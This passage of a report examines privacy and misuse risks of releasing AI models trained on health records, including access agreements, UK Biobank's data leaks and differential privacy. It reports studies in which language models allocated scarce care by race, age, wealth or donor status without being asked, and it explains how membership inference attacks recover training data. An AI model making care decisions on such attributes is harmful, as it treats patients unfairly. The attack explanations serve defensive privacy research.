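EU law goes further. The regulation creating the European Health Data Space, a system for reusing health records in research and policy, prohibits using those records for discriminatory decisions about insurance or job offers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Most of the rules on reuse apply only from March 2029, and it is unclear whether the ban would bind a company that only downloaded a model trained on the records. The EU's AI Act does not ban AI for pricing life and health insurance but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as technical documentation. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment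 has delayed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### How much would release add?

An insurer that can already predict illness gains little from another model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) judges a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. The comparison can also include data that an actor already holds. The paper set out six steps for assessing marginal risk and applied them to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons. It found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

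The table applies the six steps to an insurer that has its own claims data.

| Step | The insurer's case |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | The insurer runs a downloaded model on applicants' records and raises prices or refuses cover |
| Existing risk | It can train a model on its own customers' claims |
| Existing defences | Discrimination, insurance and data protection law, with gaps |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No documented case; the likely gains are less development work and better predictions where its claims are thin |
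| Ease of new defences | Lawmakers can restrict pricing by predicted illness, whichever model an insurer uses |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Outsiders seldom see insurers' pricing models, so they cannot tell how good these already are |

Public release probably adds little risk of misuse by large insurers, which may already be able to build similar models. Their claims records show who had which diagnosis and when, which is close to the data used to train Delphi-2M. Computing power need not be an obstacle either, since Merlin's developers needed only one graphics processor. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers in 16 US states used AI for some purpose. The uses it details are mainly approving treatments and processing claims, so the survey is evidence that insurers have the technical capacity,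 but not that they set prices by predicted disease.

The companies that applied to UK Biobank evidently wanted data they did not have. UK Biobank links medical records to lifestyle, blood tests and wearable devices, and an insurer's claims records rarely contain all of these. A released model would probably be most useful to a company that could get applicants' records but had few past customers to learn from, as a new life insurer might. An employer without workers' medical histories could do little with the model's weights alone.

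### Care that nobody tested the model for

A hospital or app developer could download a research model and use it for patients or decisions that its creators never studied. This is a concern partly because Merlin was less accurate on scans from other sites, and partly because people can easily misread a published accuracy figure.

Many news reports described life2vec as 78% accurate at predicting death. The Social Complexity Lab explains that the model predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years, and that its developers balanced the test so that half the people had died. In the real population of that age, more than 95% survive. If 50 of 1,000 people die, and the model is right about 78.8% of them and 78.8% of the survivors, it will correctly flag 39 people who die and wrongly flag 201 who live. Only about 16% of its warnings will be right, so a doctor would be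 wrong to take "78% accurate" to mean that most warnings are correct.

Experiments show that language models can also base decisions about care on characteristics that should not matter. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) tested a GPT-5 chat model in October 2025. They wrote seven scenarios in which two patients competed for something scarce, such as a fast specialist appointment or a place in a home-monitoring programme. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and that it had to choose one. The patients differed in at least two of eight attributes, including race, age, occupation and donations to the hospital.

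Gandhi and Balas collected 30,618 choices and estimated each attribute's effect separately, averaging over the order in which the patients appeared. If an attribute had no effect, the patient's chance of selection would be 50%.

| Patient | Otherwise identical competitor | Patient's chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Woman | Man | 56.8% |
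| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 41.1% |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status professional | Hourly service worker | 30.5% |

The model mostly favoured patients from disadvantaged groups, whereas hospitals have often favoured the rich and well connected. Some ethicists would defend part of that preference, but the model applied it without being asked. Other tests found a bias towards wealth. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having a high income. A hospital therefore cannot assume which patients a model will favour, and has to test it on the intended task.

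Gandhi and Balas probably measured a larger effect than a hospital would see, because their model could not declare a tie or refer the case to a doctor. It also chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time, so it often had no good basis for choosing. The study used a general-purpose model and involved no real patients.

The model was also closed, and the researchers used it through OpenAI's interface. Hosting a model therefore does not by itself prevent unsuitable use, although the host can monitor queries and block users. Kapoor and colleagues note that after an open release, developers normally do not see what people do with their model.

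### The fake life2vec sites

The life2vec case shows that fraudsters can exploit a model without having access to it. The model's developers at the Technical University of Denmark used health, work, income and other records of about six million Danes. They kept the model and data at Statistics Denmark, inaccessible from the internet, partly because such models can leak.

The life2vec paper went viral in December 2023. By 24 December, the Social Complexity Lab was warning of social media accounts and at least one fraudulent website that used life2vec's name. It named a "death calculator" that falsely claimed to run the model. According to an AFP report carried by ScienceAlert, fraudulent sites offered life expectancy predictions, often in exchange for personal data. Dunya News' *Creators of infamous 'AI death calculator' issue warning about fake sites* listed four imitators: AI Doom Calculator,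 Intelligent Death AI, Death Predictor and Telecharger. The last may be a mistake, since *télécharger* is French for "download". None of these reports gives the number of victims or describes what happened to their data.

The real model could not have provided what the sites offered, because it does not predict the age at which someone will die. The fraudsters needed only a famous name and a web form, so withholding the weights gave no protection. It may have helped them slightly, because the public had no genuine version to compare with the fakes. Open release would not have prevented the fraud either, since a fraudster could have put the real model behind the same form and collected the same data. Warning the public and removing fake sites address this kind of fraud more directly than restricting the weights.

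### Altered copies

The documented harm from retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards comes from image generators. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people adapted open models to make sexual images of specific people without their consent. People had already made such images with Photoshop and older face-swapping tools, but adapted models made this much easier for non-experts, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. They also note that users can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards if the developer lets customers fine-tune it.

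This evidence applies only partly to models trained on health records. A language model might have a filter against repeating patient notes, which someone with the weights could switch off. But a predictor such as Delphi-2M returns disease rates, so it has no refusals to remove.

The greater concern with predictors is that someone will retrain them for another purpose. Merlin's developers trained it further to estimate who would develop chronic diseases, and an insurer with scans and claims data could use the same technique to estimate future costs. A licence can forbid this, but no technical safeguard in the weights would reliably prevent it while still allowing the retraining that hospitals need. There is no documented case of anyone retraining a health-record model for this kind of misuse.

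### Why irreversible release matters when the risk looks low

Low marginal risk today is a weaker reason for open release than it seems, because the developer cannot recall the weights if the risk grows. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose open release brings a benefit of 1 unit a year, and there is a 5% chance that someone soon discovers a misuse that causes 10 units of harm a year. The expected result is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 − 10) = 0.5 units a year, so release is better than permanent secrecy. Now suppose the developer instead offers the model through a hosted interface and can shut it down as soon as the misuse appears. If hosting brings a share b of the full benefit, its expected result is 0.95 × b, ignoring any harm before the shutdown. Hosting is then better if b is more than about 0.53, so the choice depends on how much of the scientific benefit remains when researchers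 cannot download the model.

The risk could grow if attackers find better methods of membership inference or if a model's inputs become easier to get. Metcalf and Sadowski describe a model that uses smartwatch movement data to assess the risk of Parkinson's disease up to seven years before diagnosis, and some insurers already collect data from customers' watches. Rules and policies also change. UK Biobank was able to stop approving insurance companies in 2025 because it still controlled access, but it could not have taken back a model that those companies had downloaded. Its participants may withdraw their permission at any time, but that would not remove their influence from copies already in circulation.

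Some risks shrink as a released model ages. Treatments and diagnostic habits change, so an old disease predictor becomes less accurate, and an insurer will probably prefer a newer one. The privacy risk remains, because every copy of the weights retains anything memorised about individual patients.

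## What does a signed agreement prevent, and what can it not?

Developers who want to share a model's weights with other scientists without publishing them usually ask each recipient to accept an agreement. Recipients promise to follow its terms and have something to lose if they are caught breaking them, but the agreement does not limit what they are able to do with the file. Some terms are much easier to check than others.

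Stanford University has published terms for models trained on health records. In *EHRSHOT*, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) released a patient dataset and CLMBR-T-base, which predicts the next code in a patient's record. *MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2023) describes another Stanford model, which estimates the time until a medical event. The developers trained both models on the de-identified records of 2.57 million patients. They restricted access to CLMBR-T-base because they had no solid theoretical guarantee that it would not reveal medical data. As a further precaution, they read through the text entries in its vocabulary to check for protected health information.

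The *OpenMHC* agreement, also from Stanford, covers wearable-device data from 11,894 people. It includes a clause on using the data to train AI, but it does not cover models, which the developers share separately.

### The clauses and how a breach would come to light

Developers can choose from these clauses when they write an access agreement.

| Clause | What it deters | Would anyone notice a breach? |
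|---|---|---|
| Named users | Anonymous downloads and casual sharing | Seldom, because a borrowed login looks like its owner's |
| Permitted purpose | Open commercial use, such as an insurer pricing policies | If the user publishes or advertises the work, or an employee reports it |
| Secrecy | Partners disclosing trade secrets or unpublished work | Usually, if the disclosure is public |
| No redistribution | Posting the weights or passing them to colleagues | Public posts, if someone searches for them; private copies, hardly ever |
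| No re-identification or extraction | Researchers trying out attacks on real patients | Hardly ever, because the attack runs on the user's own computer |
| No clinical use | Hospitals putting a research model into routine care | Quite often, because many staff would know |
| Security duties | Careless storage, such as an open shared drive | Mostly after a leak |
| Terms for fine-tuned copies | Publishing an adapted model that still contains patient data | If the user publishes it and names the original |
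| Audit | False statements about storage and deletion | Auditors find only what is on the computers they inspect |
| Breach reporting | Hiding an accident | Only if someone else reports it |
| Publication review | Research outside the approved project | Yes, for work that reaches publication |
| Deletion | Keeping the files for later projects | Hardly ever, because nobody can prove that no copy remains |
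| Penalties | Any of these breaches, if the user has something to lose | Penalties help only where one of the other rows gives a way to notice |

Agreements are therefore strongest against organisations that act in the open. To download MOTOR, users must give their name, email address and affiliation and prove that they have completed a research ethics course, according to Shah lab's *MOTOR-T-Base*. They promise to use the model only for non-commercial purposes and not to run experiments that harm human subjects. The developers also forbid using it for real-world decisions that affect patients, providers or hospital operations. A hospital that ignored this ban would first have to convert its records into the standard codes that MOTOR needs. That would involve its IT staff and probably its lawyers, so somebody would be likely to read the terms.

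Nobody at Stanford would see what an individual did with MOTOR's weights on a laptop. The model has 143 million parameters, so at four bytes each the weights take up less than 600 megabytes and fit on a memory stick.

#### Wording written for data

Many access agreements for models borrow wording from data agreements, and it does not always fit. Under PhysioNet's credentialed licence, users promise not to try to identify any individual or institution in the restricted data and to take reasonable care not to disclose anyone's identity. But someone who runs membership inference normally already knows who the person is, so it is unclear whether the attack counts as identifying anyone. An agreement for a model should therefore name membership inference and extraction.

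A complete ban on such attacks would hinder safety research, because researchers learned most of what is known about leaks by attacking models. The developer can solve this by allowing tests that it has approved in advance.

#### Fine-tuned copies

MOTOR's developers expect users to tune the model for their own tasks, so the agreement needs to specify who may receive the tuned version. This matters for privacy if tuned models keep what the original memorised, as one medical language model did for the most part.

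Stanford does not let users of its EHRSHOT data "create derivative works", which, read literally, might stop them from publishing any model trained on the data. Its rule for OpenMHC is narrower. Users may not make derivative works that would give third parties access to the data, and they may train generative AI only if nobody can obtain or recreate OpenMHC data from the result.

The OpenMHC rule addresses the actual harm, but an honest user would struggle to prove they had complied. Finding the most exposed patients can require training hundreds of extra models, as in Knolle and colleagues' audit, and few research groups could do that for every model they train. The OpenMHC developers' summary of the agreement does not specify a test or an acceptable level of leakage. A clause that specified both would be easier to obey and enforce.

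Like Stanford's gpt-base-2048-clmbr, MOTOR comes with a Creative Commons licence and a health data licence, and the two may conflict. The Creative Commons licence normally lets people share copies and adapted versions for non-commercial purposes, and the licensor cannot revoke it for anyone who follows its terms. Someone who gave the weights to a colleague could argue that the Creative Commons licence allowed it. Developers who want to restrict a model would do better to avoid a licence designed for sharing.

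#### Reporting and penalties

OpenMHC users must promptly tell Stanford's Privacy Office about any information that might permit identification, and immediately report any re-identification. If a user breaks the agreement, Stanford can end their access and demand that they return every copy.

Under the EHRSHOT data agreement, Stanford may demand copies of the data back even from a recipient who did not cause the violation. This protects patients once Stanford knows of a problem, but it also discourages reporting, because a researcher who reports a colleague's mistake may lose the data for their own project. Researchers would probably report more accidents if they were promised leniency for doing so promptly.

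Under the same agreement, users must cover Stanford's losses and legal costs if their actions lead to a claim against it. That is a serious threat to a company or university, but less of one to a student with few assets. The money would go to Stanford. Patients do not sign these agreements, so they would usually need a separate claim under privacy law to get compensation.

### How enforcement worked at UK Biobank

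UK Biobank has tested most of these clauses on a large scale. It has shared de-identified records under material transfer agreements since 2012, and it published a detailed account after a serious breach in 2026. The agreements cover data rather than models, so the case is only an analogy.

Each research institution signs UK Biobank's standard three-year agreement, which it cannot negotiate. It may use the data only for its approved project, may not sell or pass them on, and must delete them at the end. Every year it confirms that it is complying and that everyone with access is registered. UK Biobank also compares publications with the approved project and checks that the listed authors include the registered researchers.

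#### Accidental uploads

Many scientific journals require researchers to publish their analysis code. Some UK Biobank users uploaded participants' data along with their code, usually to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* cites a *Guardian* investigation that found UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. One of the uploaded files contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates.

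A takedown notice is a demand that a website remove a file. It doesn't cover copies that visitors have already made, and UK Biobank may not know who those visitors are.

UK Biobank supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects between 2012 and mid-2024. If each of the 80 notices concerned a different project, about 2% of projects had an accident serious enough for legal action. The true share could be lower if several notices concerned the same project, or higher because some researchers removed files voluntarily and other uploads may have gone unnoticed.

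UK Biobank now relies less on researchers' promises and more on checks. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to check new files with an audit tool before posting them on GitHub. They must also register their public code accounts. UK Biobank searches GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites every day. A fast scan checks each file's full history for patterns such as participant identifiers, and an AI system then assesses whether suspicious projects expose real data. Offenders risk permanent bans and legal proceedings.

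The policy also bars researchers from posting synthetic records unless they generated them from summary statistics or by simulation, without using individual participants' data. Delphi-2M's artificial life histories would not qualify, because the model was trained on individual records.

#### Three listings on a shopping site

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar resources. Most offered either help with analysis or already public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' records. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes what the investigators learned about each.

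| What the seller offered | Approved institution | Who took the data |
|---|---|---|
| Records of all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project and used a colleague's login |
| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a sample of participant data | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital for the sample; Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital for a dataset obtained later | Unresolved |
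| A table with some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered and used a registered researcher's account |

In both resolved cases, the seller got around the named-user clause by using someone else's account. By then, most researchers worked on an online platform that blocked downloads of the original data files. They could still export their results, and nobody checked these for participants' records. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data and exported them disguised as results.

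UK Biobank's monitoring detected none of the listings, although it was already paying a company to watch the internet and the dark web. An independent expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might not have found out about them without the tip-off. After the news broke, another anonymous informant reported a Chinese training company, and staff linked a screenshot in its teaching materials to a project at Soochow University.

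Once staff knew where to look, they could trace the data quickly by matching the identifiers in a screenshot or extract to a particular project. A developer might not be able to trace leaked weights to a recipient, because every copy is identical unless the developer has marked each one differently.

#### Sanctions and their limits

UK Biobank banned four hospitals. Three were responsible for the first and third listings and for the sample in the second. The fourth, the China-Japan Union Hospital, was collaborating with Beijing Chao-Yang. UK Biobank may reconsider the bans on the last two when the investigation ends. It also told Second Xiangya Hospital to close all its approved projects, including those of researchers who had done nothing wrong. This is harsh on those researchers, but it gives institutions a strong reason to supervise their staff.

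The agreements gave UK Biobank power over the hospitals but not over Alibaba, which had not signed one. Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments supported the request. The UK data protection regulator has asked whether a third party committed a criminal offence, which is a separate matter from breach of contract.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data from these listings, but it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little of this independently. Its contractor obtained an extract connected with the third listing, so at least one seller could supply real records.

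Deletion was another weak point. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the platform became the default in 2024. By June 2026, about 700 of them had failed to confirm deleting their copies after their agreements expired. The agreement allows UK Biobank to audit institutions, and the committee recommended that it now do so, starting with the greatest risks.

On 23 April, UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone and decided not to reopen it until staff or software could check every export for participants' records. Checking exports manually at the platform's normal scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is also buying an automated system, due in 2027. BioNews reported that UK Biobank plans to reopen the platform in phases from September 2026. Researchers, most of whom had kept to their agreements, complained of interrupted analyses and missed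 thesis deadlines.

A leaked table shows participants' diagnoses directly, while leaked model weights reveal only what an attack can recover. UK Biobank's committee still sees a reasonable prospect that users could prompt trained models to reproduce participants' data. An export check works only while the records or weights stay inside the platform, so it would not help a developer who lets approved users download the model.

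### Why an agreement cannot recall a copy

Accepting terms of use did not prevent the weights of LLaMA, a general language model, from leaking. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the weights spread through file-sharing networks. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but it could not remove the copies on people's own computers. Meta had trained LLaMA on publicly available text, so the leak is evidence about how well restricted access contains weights, but not about how a leak affects patients whose records were used to train a model.

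A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) would not have solved this problem, because a contract generally binds only the people or organisations that sign it. If a developer gives a model to a partner under an NDA and one of the partner's employees passes it to a friend, the developer can sue the partner for breaking the contract but generally has no such claim against the friend, who did not sign it.

The developer may have other claims against the friend. Trade secret law can apply to someone who knew, or should have known, that the weights came from a breach of confidence. Data protection law may apply if the weights count as personal data. But the developer has to find the friend, and a court in the friend's country has to be willing to act. A judge can order a known holder to delete a file, but nobody can enforce that order against holders who can't be identified. Trade secret protection also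 ends if the secret becomes generally known.

One leak can be enough to make the weights public, so the number of holders matters as much as the wording of the agreement. If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in any year, the chance that at least one of n holders leaks them within a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
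| 50 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,500 | 78% |

The 0.1% is invented, but the pattern would be similar for other small risks. Keeping the weights longer raises the risk in the same way as adding holders, so the chance of a leak is also 39% if 50 holders keep them for ten years. A deletion clause therefore helps even if only some recipients obey it.

Partner-only access under an NDA can be safer than a data use agreement (DUA) open to any qualified applicant, because the model may have five holders instead of 500. The NDA could still be weaker on patient privacy, since it need not forbid re-identification or require the partner to report a breach.

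Few people may have a copy of a gated model. One of MOTOR's sister models from Stanford's Shah Lab was downloaded only twice in a month, according to its page. Having few copies in circulation limits the risk of a leak, but it also means few scientists are using the model.

### Secrecy clauses that hide faults

A confidentiality clause protects a company's trade secrets, but it can stop a hospital from telling others that a model misses sick patients or gives too many false alarms. Other hospitals may then buy the model without knowing about the problem, a particular risk with NDAs. An access agreement can instead require researchers to publish their findings, as UK Biobank's does.

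The US Congress dealt with part of this problem in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under a federal rule issued in 2020, developers of certified health software, which includes most hospitals' electronic record systems, generally may not restrict what people say about certain subjects, including the software's usability, its security and users' experiences with it. The protection is strongest for reports to government agencies about safety hazards. Developers may not enforce older contract terms that conflict with the rule.

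The rule still lets developers protect their intellectual property, restrict disclosure of parts of the software that users do not see, and keep products confidential while customers test them before release. A hospital could therefore describe false alarms from a model built into its certified record system, but the developer might still forbid the hospital to publish the model's weights. A research partner testing an unreleased model under an NDA would have much less protection. The rule would not normally cover a university's research model, because it applies only to developers with certified software.

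In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing more than half of the certification programme's technical criteria for software. The communications rule is a separate condition on developers, so removing those criteria would not by itself repeal it. Anyone relying on the rule should check the current text of section 170.403 in Title 45 of the federal regulations.

Partners outside the rule can negotiate similar protection. An NDA could let them publish performance results after giving the developer 30 days to check for trade secrets, and let them immediately report anything that endangers patients. A developer who refuses both terms is asking the partner to stay silent about the model's performance and its dangers to patients, as well as its design.

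### Whom an agreement does deter

Supporters of gated access can accept that agreements won't stop someone determined to misuse a model and still think them worthwhile, because most researchers are not trying to harm patients. Vetting excludes applicants who have no good reason to use a model, user training teaches the rest what to avoid, and liability gives their institutions a reason to be careful.

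How well liability deters a user depends on what they could lose. Someone weighing up a breach will be deterred if p × L is greater than G, where p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss that would follow and G is the gain. Suppose a person could sell a dataset for £1,000 with a 1% chance of getting caught. A professor who would lose a research programme worth £200,000 faces an expected loss of £2,000 and has no financial reason to sell. A temporary employee who would lose £5,000 in wages faces an expected loss of only £50. These figures are invented, but the two sellers UK Biobank's partners identified were a postgraduate and a temporary employee, neither of them a registered user.

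Heavier penalties may have little direct effect on careless people, who do not weigh the punishment against what they might gain. The researchers who uploaded records to GitHub by mistake gained nothing from it. Training and automatic checks before posting are more likely to prevent such accidents, and a signed agreement lets UK Biobank make both compulsory. A developer that released a model openly could not require either, because its users would have signed nothing.

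Nobody has reliably measured how much misuse signed agreements prevent. The UK Biobank case shows failures that came to light, but not how many people kept to the terms because they had signed them, or how many never applied. A fair test would compare similar datasets or models with and without an agreement, but nobody appears to have done one.

Signed agreements are reasonably good protection against the commercial scoring that worries many patients, at least when the company has to obtain the model from its developer. A large insurer that used MOTOR to price policies would be breaking a written promise, and its employees, its regulator or a customer's lawyers might find out. The insurer would break no such promise by using a model released under the MIT licence. Agreements are poor protection for the few patients whose records a model has memorised, because one person with a copy can attack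 the model in private and the developer is unlikely to learn of it.

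## Which technical controls can strengthen or replace an agreement?

Some technical controls work even if the user breaks the agreement. Developers can restrict how people access the model, limit what it learns about each patient, or test it for leaks of patient data before anyone exports it.

### Controls on access

Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues argue in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI in Sensitive Healthcare Data* that a hosted interface is the safest way to put a model into clinical use. They also argue that researchers seldom need to take a model out of a secure research environment. The environment's operator could keep a library of models, and other scientists could apply to use one just as they apply for data. With funding from DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, the team held workshops with members of the public, researchers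 and data custodians. In the public workshop, 82% of participants were happy for researchers to train AI on their data inside such an environment, and only 12% were happy for them to do so outside one.

Attackers can mount stronger attacks if they can inspect a model's weights, and hosting the model prevents this. But Hotchkiss and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that query restrictions prevent attacks, because the membership inference attack in the *Nature* audit by Knolle and colleagues needs only one query about the target. The newer version of the attack also compares the target's score with those of other records, 500 in the test on public X-ray models. These records can come from other people the attacker wants to test, so the extra queries don't stand out.

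A rate limit would not protect a politician whose X-ray the attacker already has, because testing one person may take only one query. It would slow down someone searching a large population, since testing 100,000 people at 100 queries a day would take almost three years. Rate limits also help against attacks that need many queries about one person or about the model as a whole, such as generating thousands of images to look for copies of real scans, or collecting enough predictions to train an imitation of the model.

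Hosts can also make the model's answers less precise. Suppose a model typically gives an X-ray a score of 2 if the X-ray was not in its training data and 4 if it was, on the logarithmic scale used in the audit. These scores correspond to probabilities of 88% and 98%. If the host rounds to the nearest 10%, an attacker still sees 90% in one case and 100% in the other. If the host returns only the word "pneumonia", the two answers are identical. Attackers can recover some of the lost information by submitting many slightly altered copies of the X-ray and noting when the answer changes, so this control works better with a rate limit.

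Coarse answers also make a model less useful. Delphi-2M is designed to estimate disease rates, and outside researchers need exact probabilities to check whether 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% actually fall ill.

Query logs help a host notice unusual query volumes and investigate complaints. They are much less likely to reveal a single membership test, because such a test looks the same as a doctor's question about a patient. The logs may also contain health data that users submitted, so the host has to protect them too.

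Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, can hide those submissions from the host. It does not protect the patients in the training data, because the user still sees the prediction. Yet custodians in the DARE UK workshop ranked it first among six techniques that would make them confident about releasing a model. Some declined to rank the techniques because they felt they didn't know enough, and the result suggests that some who did rank them also knew too little.

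### Pseudonymised training text

Hospitals that train language models on clinical notes can first use software to find names, places and dates and replace them with realistic invented ones. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, tested whether this pseudonymisation makes the models less accurate. They used two versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. One had been trained on about 2.8 billion words of Swedish hospital records, and the other on a pseudonymised copy of the same records. They then trained both further for five clinical tasks, with either original or pseudonymised examples, and compared 300 models in all. Pseudonymising the text at both stages of training did not harm performance.

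However, the software makes errors. If it finds 98% of a million names, 20,000 real names remain in the text. It can also mistake a medical word such as "fracture" for a name and replace it. Some replacements are easy to spot. In one example, a patient goes skiing in Kluk, which readers who know Swedish geography would find unlikely.

Pseudonymising records makes a leaked passage less harmful, but it does not stop a model from memorising the passage. Even perfect pseudonymisation software would leave the patient's medical history in place, which may be enough to identify them. Pseudonymisation also does not protect scans or laboratory results.

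### Differential privacy and its bound

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record. Developers normally train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on small batches of records. With differential privacy, they also cap how much each record can change the weights and add random noise to each update. The noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular record contributed.

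Because of the noise, training twice on the same data produces different models, so the guarantee concerns probabilities. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record. Let S be any set of models that the training method M might produce. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values of both give stronger protection.

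A limit on membership inference follows directly. Whatever method an attacker uses, it examines a model and answers "member" or "not a member" for a given record. Let S be the set of models for which the answer is "member". If the training data included the record, P[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true-positive rate. If they did not, P[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false-positive rate. Therefore:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

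Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% and δ is small enough to ignore. With ε = 1, the attack can detect at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula's cap is 2,981%, which is no limit because a detection rate can't exceed 100%. The swapped inequality gives a cap of 99.97%, so the attack could still detect nearly every member.

The inequality also means that a positive result from an attack can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε.

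| ε | Most members an attack can detect, at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest chance that a positive is right, if 1% are members | Highest chance, if 50% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

In the earlier example of a politician with a 50% chance of having taken part in a study, a positive result raised that chance to 98%. With ε = 1, no attack could raise it above 73%.

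These figures are upper limits, and real attacks may fall well short of them. A model with ε = 8 can therefore leak less than an unprotected one, but the developer cannot promise this to patients based on the formula. Hotchkiss and colleagues report a general consensus that ε values below 1 give strong protection and that values above 10 are unlikely to give robust protection.

#### Patients with several records

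Developers often apply the differential privacy guarantee to each record instead of each patient. Suppose a patient contributes five X-rays and the record-level guarantee has ε = 1. Removing one X-ray from the training data can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e, so removing all five can change it by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. At a 1% false-positive rate, the maximum chance of detecting that the data was used in training rises from 2.7% for one X-ray to 99.3% for all five. The allowance δ also grows.

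To give this patient the protection that ε = 1 suggests, the developer would need ε = 0.2 for each record and a smaller δ, or could cap the combined influence of all the patient's records (patient-level differential privacy). Either approach usually requires more noise in training. A patient can easily have more than five records; the mammography dataset in the *Nature* audit averages 18.5 images per woman.

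#### The experiment by Knolle and colleagues

Knolle and colleagues tested record-level differential privacy on the mammograms and on electrocardiograms (ECGs). They trained 200 models at each privacy level, set δ to one divided by the dataset size, and scored every patient as in the main audit. They also calculated the highest attack AUC possible for a single record under the guarantee.

Attacks became less successful as ε fell. In most settings, no patient's score exceeded the calculated limit, although many patients had contributed several records. At ε = 1, some scores did exceed it. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which covered single records, while the scores covered whole patients. Using each patient's highest score may also have inflated some of the results. Knolle and colleagues conclude that fully protecting everyone requires a patient-level guarantee.

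### What privacy costs in accuracy

The evidence is mixed on how much accuracy models lose with differential privacy. Hotchkiss and colleagues trained three types of model with and without it, ran a membership inference attack on each, and measured accuracy with the F1 score.

| Type of model | F1, ordinary | F1, private | Attack score, ordinary | Attack score, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
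| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.735 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The support vector machine, an older method that keeps some of its training records as reference points, became much safer but far less accurate. The random forest lost accuracy and remained almost as exposed as before. The neural network had leaked little on average to begin with.

Results on images are better. Hotchkiss and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which privacy protection barely reduced the performance of a model that outlined structures on CT scans, but lowered the AUC of a model that classified chest X-rays from 0.96 to 0.85, or to 0.88 with a weaker guarantee. Knolle and colleagues cite several newer studies in which strong privacy guarantees reduced performance only slightly. They also say their own private models could probably have been more accurate, because they chose the training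 settings at a very weak privacy level (ε = 100) and reused them at stricter levels.

Patients with rare diseases are likely to lose most from differential privacy, so average accuracy is not the best measure of the loss. The inequality that restricts an attacker also restricts what a model can learn from a few people. Let S be the set of models that recognise a certain rare disease, and suppose only one patient in the training data has it. With a patient-level ε of 1, including that patient can make training at most 2.7 times as likely to produce a model that recognises the disease. If the chance was 1% without the patient, it is still below 3% with them. A model can still learn to recognise a disease with thousands of cases, because it can learn the pattern without relying on any one person.

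The experiment by Knolle and colleagues did not measure this loss of accuracy, because the ECG models sorted recordings into five broad categories and the mammography models estimated breast density. A developer considering differential privacy should therefore report accuracy separately for rare conditions and small patient groups. These patients are often the most exposed without differential privacy, so they stand to gain the most privacy from it, but their diagnoses would probably also suffer the most.

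Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools. Lack of skill is one likely reason. At the DARE UK researcher workshop, about 79% of participants rated researchers' ability to use privacy techniques at 5 or less out of 10.

### Synthetic copies and deletion

A developer can keep the original model in a secure environment and release a second one trained only on synthetic records. Delphi-2M's developers have trained such a model. The method protects patients only if the generator has not copied their records. Vakili and colleagues warn that a language model may reproduce its training text when it writes synthetic notes. Making the records less realistic reduces this risk, but the second model then learns less from them. If the developer trains the generator with differential privacy,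 the privacy guarantee also covers everything computed from the generator's output, including the second model.

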